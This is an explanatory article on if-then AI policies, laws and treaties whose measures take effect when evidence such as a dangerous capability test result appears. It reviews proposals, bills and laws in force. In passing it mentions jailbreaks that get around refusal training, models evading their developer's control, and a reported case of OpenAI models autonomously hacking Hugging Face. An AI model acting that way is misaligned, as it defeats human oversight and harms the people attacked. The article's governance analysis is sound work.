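# If-then AI policies: laws that take effect when specified evidence appears

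## What is an if-then AI policy?

An if-then AI policy is a law or treaty that governments adopt now but whose binding measures take effect only when specified evidence appears. The evidence might be a test result showing that an AI model has a dangerous ability, or signs that a model is acting against its developers' intentions. The measures can range from reporting requirements to a halt in training.

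Under an if-then AI policy, for example, if an AI model can guide a novice through making a weapon that could kill large numbers of people, its developer might be barred from releasing the model, or even keeping a copy, without specified protections. Holden Karnofsky (2024) set out this case in detail in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The novice he describes has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. He suggested that the model's help becomes intolerable when it gives such a person roughly a 10 percent chance of success.

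The protections cover the model's release and storage. Determined users must reliably fail to extract weapons advice, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its output. Both protections matter because developers mostly rely on training models to refuse dangerous requests. Users have found patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusal training. A developer that could not provide both protections would have to withhold the model, and would probably have to pause further development once tests showed that the model was close to being able to give such advice.

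Karnofsky judged in 2024 that even the best models probably fell short of this ability, but this is less clear for newer models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers added safeguards to new models during 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The report is a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

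If-then AI policies concern frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Because the same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer, a developer trying to build a better research assistant may also make the model better at giving advice on weapons.

### The parts of a policy

The weapons rule has five parts: a trigger, a way of measuring it, an authority that decides whether it has occurred, a response, and a condition for lifting the response. Any if-then policy needs some version of each.

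The trigger is the condition that brings the measure into effect. Here it is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, treat such thresholds as conditions for permission, so a developer may go ahead if the model is below the threshold, or if it is above the threshold and adequate safeguards are in place.

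Another possible trigger is evidence of misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Unlike in the weapons case, a misaligned system could do harm without a malicious person being involved. The pace of AI research could also be a trigger. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) propose agreeing in advance on a clear "trigger point", for example when AI systems have automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. They worry that a run of modest advances may never produce a moment when everyone agrees that something serious is under way.

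A drafter must also choose which stage of a technology's spread will trigger the law. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes the demonstration of a capability, its use in practice and the transformation of society, which may come years apart. It recommends tying security and safety policies to the demonstration. This is clearly right for the weapons rule, since a law triggered by widespread use would take effect only after the advice had spread.

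Measurement usually means an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Karnofsky started from an experiment that nobody could run, in which researchers would give determined novices basic equipment, the model and an instruction to make and release a real weapon, then compare them with a group that lacked the model. Researchers can approximate this with laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that use a harmless substitute. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model, advising novices over a chat channel, and turn the transcripts into quick automated questions. The easiest tests to run check only knowledge of chemistry and biology, and these were the most common in 2024. A model that does badly on these questions is probably a poor weapons adviser, but good results don't show that it could guide a novice through months of laboratory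 work.

Because the tests are rough, a policy can set the alarm below the level of real concern to leave a buffer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It planned to test at every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) and aimed for a sixfold buffer. A model that just misses the alarm at one test can grow at most fourfold before the next, reaching two-thirds of the level of concern. The next test should therefore catch it in time, provided that ability rises with compute as the company expected.

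A test score has no legal effect until somebody decides that the test was sound and that the result meets the condition. The trigger authority is the person or body whose finding legally establishes that the trigger has been met. Karnofsky's example does not specify a trigger authority, since he wrote it for "a company or regulator" to adopt. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that states need to know well before any model crosses a threshold who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise. They point to climate negotiations, where disagreement over where a threshold lies can block joint action.

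The response is the measure that the trigger brings into effect, and one trigger can have several responses. Karnofsky considered adding a ban on publishing the weights of a model that has the weapons capability, because publication would let anyone remove the safeguards. He left the question open because published weights greatly benefit researchers and smaller firms, and a risk might be serious enough to justify tighter security at a company but not the loss of those benefits.

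The last part of an if-then policy is the condition for lifting the response. Under the weapons rule, a developer may release the model once both protections are in place. The danger might also recede for reasons outside AI. Karnofsky noted that tight enough controls on precursor materials and DNA synthesis could make such weapons infeasible even with expert advice. A well-drafted policy would allow for that, and for the trigger becoming outdated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recommends mechanisms for changing threshold values and, where necessary, replacing the metric.

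### Acting too early and acting too late

AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. This creates what Bengio, Clare and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. An if-then policy lets a legislature do the slow work of drafting and negotiation early while postponing most of the burden until the specified evidence appears.

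An if-then policy also removes the need to predict when its threshold will be met. Mengesha and colleagues contrast if-then thresholds with the usual "predict-then-act" approach, in which a government ranks risks by likelihood and impact and prepares for those at the top. They argue that this approach works poorly for AI because expert timelines differ by orders of magnitude. They describe evaluations under an if-then rule as tripwires rather than forecasts.

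This is true of timing, but whoever drafts the trigger must still predict what kind of evidence will come before the harm, and that it will come early enough for the response to work. Mengesha and colleagues, arguing against risk rankings, note that pandemic influenza topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the government's preparations did not account for the symptomless transmission characteristic of COVID-19. An if-then law could fail in the same way if its drafters anticipate the right category of disaster but get the details wrong.

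Another reason to settle terms in advance is that, as MacAskill and Moorhouse observe, some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Two rival states might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the power and resources from very advanced AI over a 20 percent chance of getting all of it, and so agree beforehand to share. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that incentive to share. Restraints on developers are likewise easier to accept before anyone knows whose model they will stop.

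### Where the idea came from

The idea that oversight should tighten as AI improves predates the term "if-then." *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (May 2023) models regulation as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. Industry moves first by default, but the regulator does so once AI passes a set capability threshold.

The best-known early statement is *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a short consensus paper that 24 researchers published that October. They asked for safety standards that depend on what a model can do. They also asked major companies to lay out "if-then commitments" immediately, to serve until regulation was complete. These would state the specific safety measures a company would take if it found specific "red-line" capabilities in its systems. *Science* published a revised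 version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024. Without setting out a detailed design, it applied the idea to law and called for policies that trigger automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, so that strict requirements take effect if progress is fast and relax if it slows.

Karnofsky did much of that design work in a September 2024 paper with "if-then commitments" in its title, though he credited the term to an earlier paper. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such policies, and 16 companies had promised to write them. He expected voluntary practice to lead to law. For a year or two, more organisations would publish commitments and find out which tests and protections were workable. Industry standards and outside audits would follow, and in "imaginably as soon as two or so years" regulators could build on whatever had proved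 practical. Two years have passed, and legislators have made a start, mostly with transparency and reporting requirements.

Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had financial exposure, through her, to both Anthropic and OpenAI. He had also helped develop the framework in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and had privately encouraged companies to adopt it. Given these ties, a reader might reasonably discount his view that it was too early for governments to prescribe specific commitments, which suited the companies. But he also wrote that AI developers should face stricter regulation than they would impose on themselves, and he gave a long, candid list of the framework's weaknesses.

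Several of these weaknesses carry over from company policies to laws. The science of testing was so young that he described the work as "experimenting and prototyping", and he warned that if dangerous abilities arrived within a few years, the commitments might not be ready to contain them. Testers can probably never rule out that a model has a given ability, because better prompting or further training may bring it out later. He conceded that the framework is unlikely to be cautious enough for people who think the danger is huge and imminent. Others doubt that anyone can usefully weigh the drawbacks and benefits of an innovation in advance.

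He also thought the approach poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents, because there is no obvious point at which to act. And the most important risks may be those nobody has written a trigger for. He replied that some protections, such as strong security for model weights, help against many dangers, including unforeseen ones. That is a fair defence of those protections, but it is also a reason to require them without waiting for a trigger.

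### How it differs from other kinds of rule

Bengio, Clare and colleagues define if-then commitments broadly enough to include both company frameworks and government regulations. Company frameworks work differently from regulations, and both differ from emergency powers and from rules that take effect immediately.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What starts the measure | Who can prevent or undo it |
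|---|---|---|---|
| If-then law | Every developer within the law's scope | A finding that the trigger has been met | The legislature, by changing the law |
| Voluntary commitment | The company that made it | The company's own finding | The company, by changing its policy |
| Rule that applies at once | Every developer within the law's scope | The law's entry into force | The legislature, by changing the law |
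| Discretionary emergency power | Whoever is subject to the official's order | An official's decision to act | The official, by declining to act |

Voluntary commitments usually appear in a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards. Twelve companies issued or updated one in 2025. Such a policy cannot restrain competitors, and Karnofsky accepted that early versions might need an "escape clause" releasing a company from its promises if a less careful rival was close to overtaking it. A national law removes the need for that clause when the law also covers the rival, but it does not restrain developers abroad, so he thought international coordination would probably be necessary too.

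*Taking control*, a set of proposals from October 2023, recommends that governments prohibit the development of any AI system above a predetermined amount of computing power, with a multinational body to enforce the cap. This rule would apply from the first day and would not depend on any discovery about what AI can do. Its threshold only determines which projects the prohibition covers, much as a weight limit determines which lorries may use a bridge.

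In its strict form, an if-then law is self-executing, meaning that once the trigger has been met, the response takes effect without any further decision by a legislature or official. An emergency power also depends on events, but it leaves the choice of response to an official. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote in 2023 that governments must be prepared to halt development "in response to worrying capabilities" until adequate protections are ready. A law could meet that request by allowing a minister to order a halt, but the minister could then decide against it, perhaps under pressure from industry or for fear of falling behind another country. Under a strict if-then law, the minister could not refuse to impose the halt, but someone would still have to find that the trigger had been met. Unless the law gives that finding to someone else, the minister may still be able to prevent the halt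 by rejecting the test result.

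## Which if-then measures have been proposed for AI, and which exist?

No law in the United States or the European Union yet halts a frontier model automatically when a test reveals a dangerous capability. Officials have some power to restrict a model at their discretion, and several laws require developers to report serious incidents. Legislators, researchers and Anthropic have proposed going further. Their proposals differ in what evidence would trigger action, and even more in how much they leave to someone's judgement once that evidence appears.

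### Proposals that aim to be automatic

Martin Skladany, who teaches law at Penn State, proposes in *Adaptive AI Laws* that legislatures pass several sets of rules at once and let events determine which apply. If job losses mount, for example, one set would bring in supplementary unemployment benefits, higher taxes on the rich or a universal wage. If employment grows, another would improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies. Some measures would work as sliding scales, with taxes on the wealthy rising as incomes become more unequal.

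Others would have a hard trigger. For instance, once models reached a predetermined benchmark, developers could no longer train them on research about human weaknesses, such as herd behaviour, that a model might exploit to manipulate people. Skladany also suggests a law might at some point ban companies from connecting AI models that design biological agents to robots that can make them.

He argues that companies would benefit from knowing in advance which rules they would face. His examples don't specify who would decide that a condition had been met, which matters more for some triggers than for others. Statistics offices already publish the unemployment rate, so a law could refer to that figure, but it would then also take effect in an ordinary recession. To avoid this, the law would have to count only jobs lost to AI, and someone would have to distinguish those from jobs lost for other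 reasons.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), proposes an "automatability trigger", which is based on the cost of complying with a law rather than on the danger the law addresses. AI systems are getting better at testing other models, compiling reports and watching for incidents, so the cost of complying with AI regulation should fall. A legislature could pass a law now but have it take effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work.

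The paper illustrates the idea with a bill that would fine anyone who exports certain model weights without authorisation. The bill would cover any model that used more than $10 million of computing in training and that, compared with the internet alone, raises a novice's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50 percent or halves the cost of doing so. Checking whether a model meets these criteria relies heavily on human experts, whom a small company may not be able to afford. The bill would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated tool could do the checking. The tool could wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of the models the bill doesn't cover and miss no more than 1 percent of those it does. It would also have to cost at most $10,000 per model and be available to every firm on fair terms. All these figures are placeholders.

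The sample clause is not strictly self-executing, because the Secretary decides "in their reasonable discretion" whether its condition has been met. A Secretary who disliked the law could delay it by finding fault with every tool. The paper also acknowledges that the law might start too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before the tools do.

The error rates make a late start more likely. To show that a tool misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous models, testers must try it on dangerous models. Even a perfect tool would have to identify about 300 of them in a row to give 95 percent confidence that its miss rate was below 1 percent. Testers might reach that number by using altered copies of a few models, but the law could hardly take effect before the first dangerous models existed. Automation would also do little to ease some duties, since an AI agent can run tests and file reports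 but cannot physically guard a data centre or shorten a mandatory six-month wait.

The European Commission proposed a similar trigger for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that would help companies comply were running late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, under which the duties would start only after it had confirmed that standards or other compliance aids were available. They would start six months after that confirmation for systems in listed sensitive uses, and 12 months after it for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Without that confirmation, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028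 for the second.

The European Parliament and the member states dropped the trigger and made those two backstop dates the fixed start. The amendments have been in force since 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Companies now know when the duties begin, and nobody has to rule on whether the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, legislators will have to either let duties take effect that companies cannot easily meet or pass another delay. The Commission's version included a latest start date, which LawAI's sample clause lacks. Such a date would prevent a missing tool or a reluctant Secretary from postponing the law indefinitely.

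In late 2024, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty to address the danger that humans lose control of AI. The signatories, which should include at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to a loss of control. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to evaluate models, would decide how close is too close. Existing models and specialised systems, such as those for climate modelling, would be unaffected. A company could also keep developing more general systems if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below a set level, perhaps 0.002 percent a year, a figure the Observatory took from nuclear safety.

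The treaty would let development continue until the danger was close, which makes it easier to accept than an immediate pause, but critics have compared this to racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop. They have also asked how countries would verify that their rivals had halted. A regulator that took the exemption's 0.002 percent standard seriously might have to refuse every application. Engineers can estimate the risk from a reactor because they have decades of data on how its components fail, but nobody has comparable data on losing control of an AI system. The treaty remains a proposal. Even if governments signed it, the halt would depend on the institutes' finding and on each government enforcing it at home.

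### Bills that would let the government stop a model

The most detailed American bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It followed their broader discussion draft, which also covered workforce development and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

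The bill's main trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping someone develop a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". The definition includes no test score, so somebody has to judge what evidence is enough.

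For the largest developers, private evaluators would make that judgement first. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need assessments from organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. If a new capability undermined an earlier favourable assessment, the evaluator would have to report this within seven days. It would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. These reporting duties are if-then measures in the strict sense, because the evaluator's own finding triggers them without an official's approval.

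Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary "may" respond to the referral by suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use, but would not have to act. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary could skip that step if the danger was too imminent to wait. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

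An order could be a complete halt, or it could apply only to certain users or uses, or only while specified safeguards were missing, so the Secretary could in effect write an if-then rule for a single model. It would normally also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. A company that defied an order would face civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

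The provisions that work automatically mostly favour the developer. The Secretary may impose an order but must lift it once the danger has passed or the developer has met the conditions for lifting it, and an order expires unless the Secretary renews it. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials may raise that threshold, which would narrow the bill's coverage, but may not lower it. Raising it would spare smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. But better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less computation, and Congress would have to amend the law to cover a dangerous model below the threshold.

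Anthropic has circulated a rival draft among legislators, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Its trigger is close to the FRONTIER Act's, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The trigger is a foreseeable and imminent risk that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control will cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. As under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. But the department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model instead of issuing an order itself, and no other agency or official could suspend it.

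The draft drew days of criticism from AI safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

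The critics also objected that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering companies the easiest audits at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Since the draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, only Congress could make those rules stricter.

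The critics are right that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than the FRONTIER Act would. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and a court can set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to win in court before it can block anything. Hashim did find that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security and on the risks of automating AI research.

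Anthropic had a recent reason to distrust official discretion. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered it to obtain approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this as an unprecedented use of export control laws. In practice, according to a commentary by LawAI, the company had to withdraw public access to Fable entirely. Requiring officials to persuade a judge would protect companies from capricious orders, but it would slow officials down even when they act carefully.

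Anthropic's position seems to have shifted over the year. Quartz (2026) reported that in June the company asked Congress for a law that would let officials block or delay the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe. After the October leak, Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. The promised revision concerns state laws, not the court procedure, which was one of the critics' main objections.

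In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access to companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pace of frontier AI in general. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build more capable successors with ever less human involvement. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but he now thinks developers must slow down.

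The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would be a poor way to enforce such a speed limit. It requires an imminent risk of disaster in a single incident, and a company could hand more and more of its research to AI without any one step meeting that test. A speed limit needs a trigger based on how much of the research AI is doing or how fast capabilities are rising. Amodei called his principles an "early outline", and they have no legal force.

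### Emergency powers with looser triggers

Other proposals would give officials more discretion over what counts as an emergency. In July 2026 Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties introduced a bill that would require AI companies to have a "kill switch". The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models hacked the AI startup Hugging Face autonomously and without anyone intending it. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the power as covering systems that the department deems capable of "catastrophic harm".

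A model can be capable of catastrophic harm for years while its safeguards hold, so a trigger based on capability could apply much earlier than one based on imminent danger. That gives officials more time to act, but it also lets them shut down a model that is doing no harm. The bill's kill switch is useful because a company can't carry out a shutdown order without a reliable way to shut the model down. Companies have to build and test the switch in advance, so this requirement cannot wait for a trigger.

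Two more plans followed within a day of each other in November. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a bipartisan SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), proposes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Jacobs described the plan as a floor that states could build on, whereas the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override some state laws. The sponsors were still seeking comments on the text of the bill, so it is too early to say how much discretion officials would have in using the emergency power.

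California had published its own recommendations the day before. They call for the state to set baseline safety standards, replacing those that each company now writes for itself. Like the federal plans, they provide for emergency shutdowns. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for risk managers, criticizes the California and federal proposals for leaving their triggers undefined and relying on untested controls. This criticism is fair for an outline or a set of recommendations, but less so for the FRONTIER Act, which defines catastrophic risk at length, though it still leaves the Secretary to decide what evidence proves it.

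### Laws already in force

American state laws on frontier AI mostly apply without a trigger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, regardless of test results. They must also publish a report when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar transparency duties. Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 in 2026. *A view from DC*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, highlights the bill's requirement for independent third-party audits. These laws require a company to explain how it handles dangerous capabilities, but they do not set a capability threshold at which it has to stop.

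The state laws do contain one conditional duty, to report serious incidents. In California, a developer that discovers a critical safety incident must tell the state within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York requires reports within 72 hours. In practice the developer is its own trigger authority, because the deadlines run only from when it discovers or recognises the incident.

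The EU's AI Act goes further by presuming that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model for large-scale risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. No official has to make a finding first, so of the measures now in force for frontier models, this is the closest to self-executing. The developer can argue that its model lacks these capabilities, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees. However, the trigger is the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can calculate before anyone has tested what the model can do.

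The Act also gives the Commission a discretionary power over such models, enforceable since August 2026. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a large-scale risk, the Commission may require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer that refuses.

The table lists the conditional measures, starting with those that leave least to official judgement.

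| Measure | Trigger | Trigger authority | Response | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the largest models | Training computation above 10²⁵ operations | None needed for the presumption | Notification, testing, risk reduction and incident reports | In force |
| State incident reporting | A serious safety incident | The developer, in practice | Report to the state | In force in California; starts in New York in January 2027 |
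| FRONTIER Act, evaluators' duty | Imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed evaluator | Referral to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours | Bill in the House |
| Adaptive AI laws | Social effects such as job losses, or a model reaching a benchmark | Open | Benefits, taxes, restrictions or bans | Academic proposal |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | AI too close to a loss of control | National AI safety institutes | Halt to potentially unsafe training | Nonprofit's proposal |
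| Digital Omnibus, original version | Standards or other compliance aids available | European Commission | High-risk duties start 6 or 12 months later | Replaced by fixed dates |
| Automatability trigger | An accurate, affordable compliance tool exists | Secretary of Commerce, in the sample clause | The law takes effect a month later | Academic proposal |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions | Block on release or use | Unofficial draft; company has promised changes |
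| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Optional suspension or restriction | Bill in the House |
| EU AI Act, restriction power | Serious concern about a large-scale risk | European Commission | Optional restriction, withdrawal or recall | In force |
| "Kill switch" bill | Emergency involving a system capable of catastrophic harm | Department of Homeland Security | Optional shutdown order | Introduced in July 2026 |
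| SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger | Federal government | Emergency power to stop a model | Outline only |
| California's recommendations | Imminent catastrophe | For the legislature to settle | Emergency shutdown | Recommendations only |

### A ban instead of a trigger

A September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, usually understood as AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. It would also create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The ban would apply without evidence of danger, so it would not depend on a warning arriving in time. But the department would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligence, and it would have to do so while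 they were in development, because the ban would be of little use once someone had built one.

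## Why might people who doubt the danger accept an if-then law?

People who fear an AI catastrophe and people who think the fear is overblown are unlikely to agree on a ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose. They might still agree on an if-then law, because they expect it to have different effects. Those who think the specified evidence will never appear expect the law to require only monitoring, while those who think it will appear soon expect the law to protect them.

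Karnofsky made this argument for his weapons rule, which he thought could be "an appealing compromise" between the two groups. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) applies an earlier version to voluntary company policies. METR expected such policies to appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry. Development would stop if dangerous capabilities appeared and continue if they did not, provided the evaluations were accurate enough to tell.

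Accepting a law is a bigger commitment for a doubter than accepting a company policy, because the law's restrictions will start without another vote, and only a repeal can stop them if the trigger turns out to be badly chosen.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows when the bargain works. Suppose a safety measure causes a loss of 100 in money, delay and forgone benefits, but prevents a loss of 400 if a certain danger arrives. Monitoring for the danger costs 2. Let p be the chance that the danger arrives, and q the chance that, if it does, the trigger works in time and the measure holds.

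Under an if-then law, society always pays 2 for monitoring. If the danger arrives, society pays 100 for the measure when the law works and loses 400 when it doesn't. The expected cost is therefore:

2 + p[100q + 400(1 − q)]

Doing nothing has an expected cost of 400p. Acting now costs 100 whether or not the danger ever arrives. If q is 0.8, the expected cost of the if-then law comes to 2 + 160p, which gives these figures:

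| Person | Chance of danger (p) | Do nothing | If-then law | Act now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter | 0.05 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Undecided | 0.25 | 100 | 42 | 100 |
| Worried | 0.6 | 240 | 98 | 100 |
| Very worried | 0.9 | 360 | 146 | 100 |

The doubter and the worried person both do best under the if-then law, even though the worried person thinks the danger is 12 times as likely. With these costs, the law is the cheapest option for anyone who puts the danger between about 0.8 percent and 61 percent, so the two sides don't have to agree on how likely it is.

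They do have to think the trigger will work, and this matters much more to the worried person, who saves only 2 by choosing the if-then law over acting now. That person prefers acting now once q falls below about 0.79, and the very worried person prefers the law only if q is above 0.97. The doubter prefers the law to doing nothing until q falls below about 0.13. A poorly designed trigger would therefore lose the support of worried people long before it lost the doubters.

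The comparison slightly favors acting now, because it assumes that a measure designed before anyone has seen the danger will work perfectly and that acting now is politically possible. Suppose q is only 0.5, so the if-then law costs the worried person 152. Holding out for immediate action would cost 100 if it succeeded and 240 if it left the country with no law. The worried person should hold out only if the chance of success is above about 63 percent.

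Strict AI regulation looks unlikely to pass now in the United States. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that some members of the new Congress want heavy-handed regulation. But their bills would have to survive a veto from an administration that favours a light touch. A legislator who would rather act now might reasonably settle for an if-then law, though it wouldn't be her first choice. METR edited its proposal after some early readers objected that it might seem to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause that the world could reliably achieve.

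Doubters may also be wrong to assume that governments will leave companies alone if there is no law. A Cato Institute analysis of the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act criticises the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model. It describes the process behind the order as ad hoc, and contrasts it with a published system that tells companies what they must do before releasing a model. For a doubter who puts the danger at 5 percent, each 10 percent chance of a needless crackdown costing 100 would add 9.5 to the expected cost of having no law. This is probably the best argument for an if-then law for doubters. It holds only if the law also limits the other powers officials could use, since otherwise companies would face a crackdown as well as the law's own restrictions.

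The formula leaves out false alarms, which are a doubter's main risk. Each 10 percentage points of probability that the trigger fires without any danger adds the same 9.5 to the doubter's expected loss, nearly wiping out the law's advantage over doing nothing. How often a real trigger would misfire depends on the tests it relies on.

### Why many doubters still object

The compromise argument assumes that doubters expect the trigger will not be met. But some of them expect AI to gain the capability in question and doubt that it will do much harm. Someone who puts the danger at 5 percent, but thinks the trigger has an 80 percent chance of being met even if there is no danger, has an expected loss of 86 under the if-then law and 20 under doing nothing. The compromise has become harder to justify to such people since 2024, because several developers can no longer rule out that their models would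 meaningfully help a novice make a weapon.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the best-known sceptics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology rather than a potentially uncontrollable superintelligence. They worry less about a sudden catastrophe than about inequality, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the concentration of power.

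Kapoor and Narayanan accept that terrorists will probably find some use for AI, but they disagree with the reasoning behind a weapons trigger. The trigger makes sense if most would-be attackers are held back by a lack of expert advice. Their 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, points out that attackers also need materials, specialised equipment and hands-on skill. They favour screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking access to dangerous materials. If a test showed that a model could help someone build a weapon, they could accept the result and still think that the government should tighten those controls rather than restrict the model.

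Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked in the White House science office, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he thinks a superintelligence is fairly unlikely to become an enemy of humanity. His interviewer suggested that how plausible people find a loss of control may be the strongest predictor of their views on AI governance. Someone with Ball's view might accept a trigger for bioweapons but reject one for misalignment, so a law that combined the two could lose votes that either would have won alone.

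People also disagree about the response. In the worked example, everyone thinks the measure would prevent the loss, but Narayanan and Kapoor think many restrictions on access to AI would make catastrophic risks worse. Licensing and bans on publishing model weights leave fewer companies in the market, so more products depend on the same model and share its weaknesses. Fewer outside researchers can study the models closely. Using a trigger to delay a restriction doesn't help to persuade someone who thinks the restriction would be harmful whenever it started.

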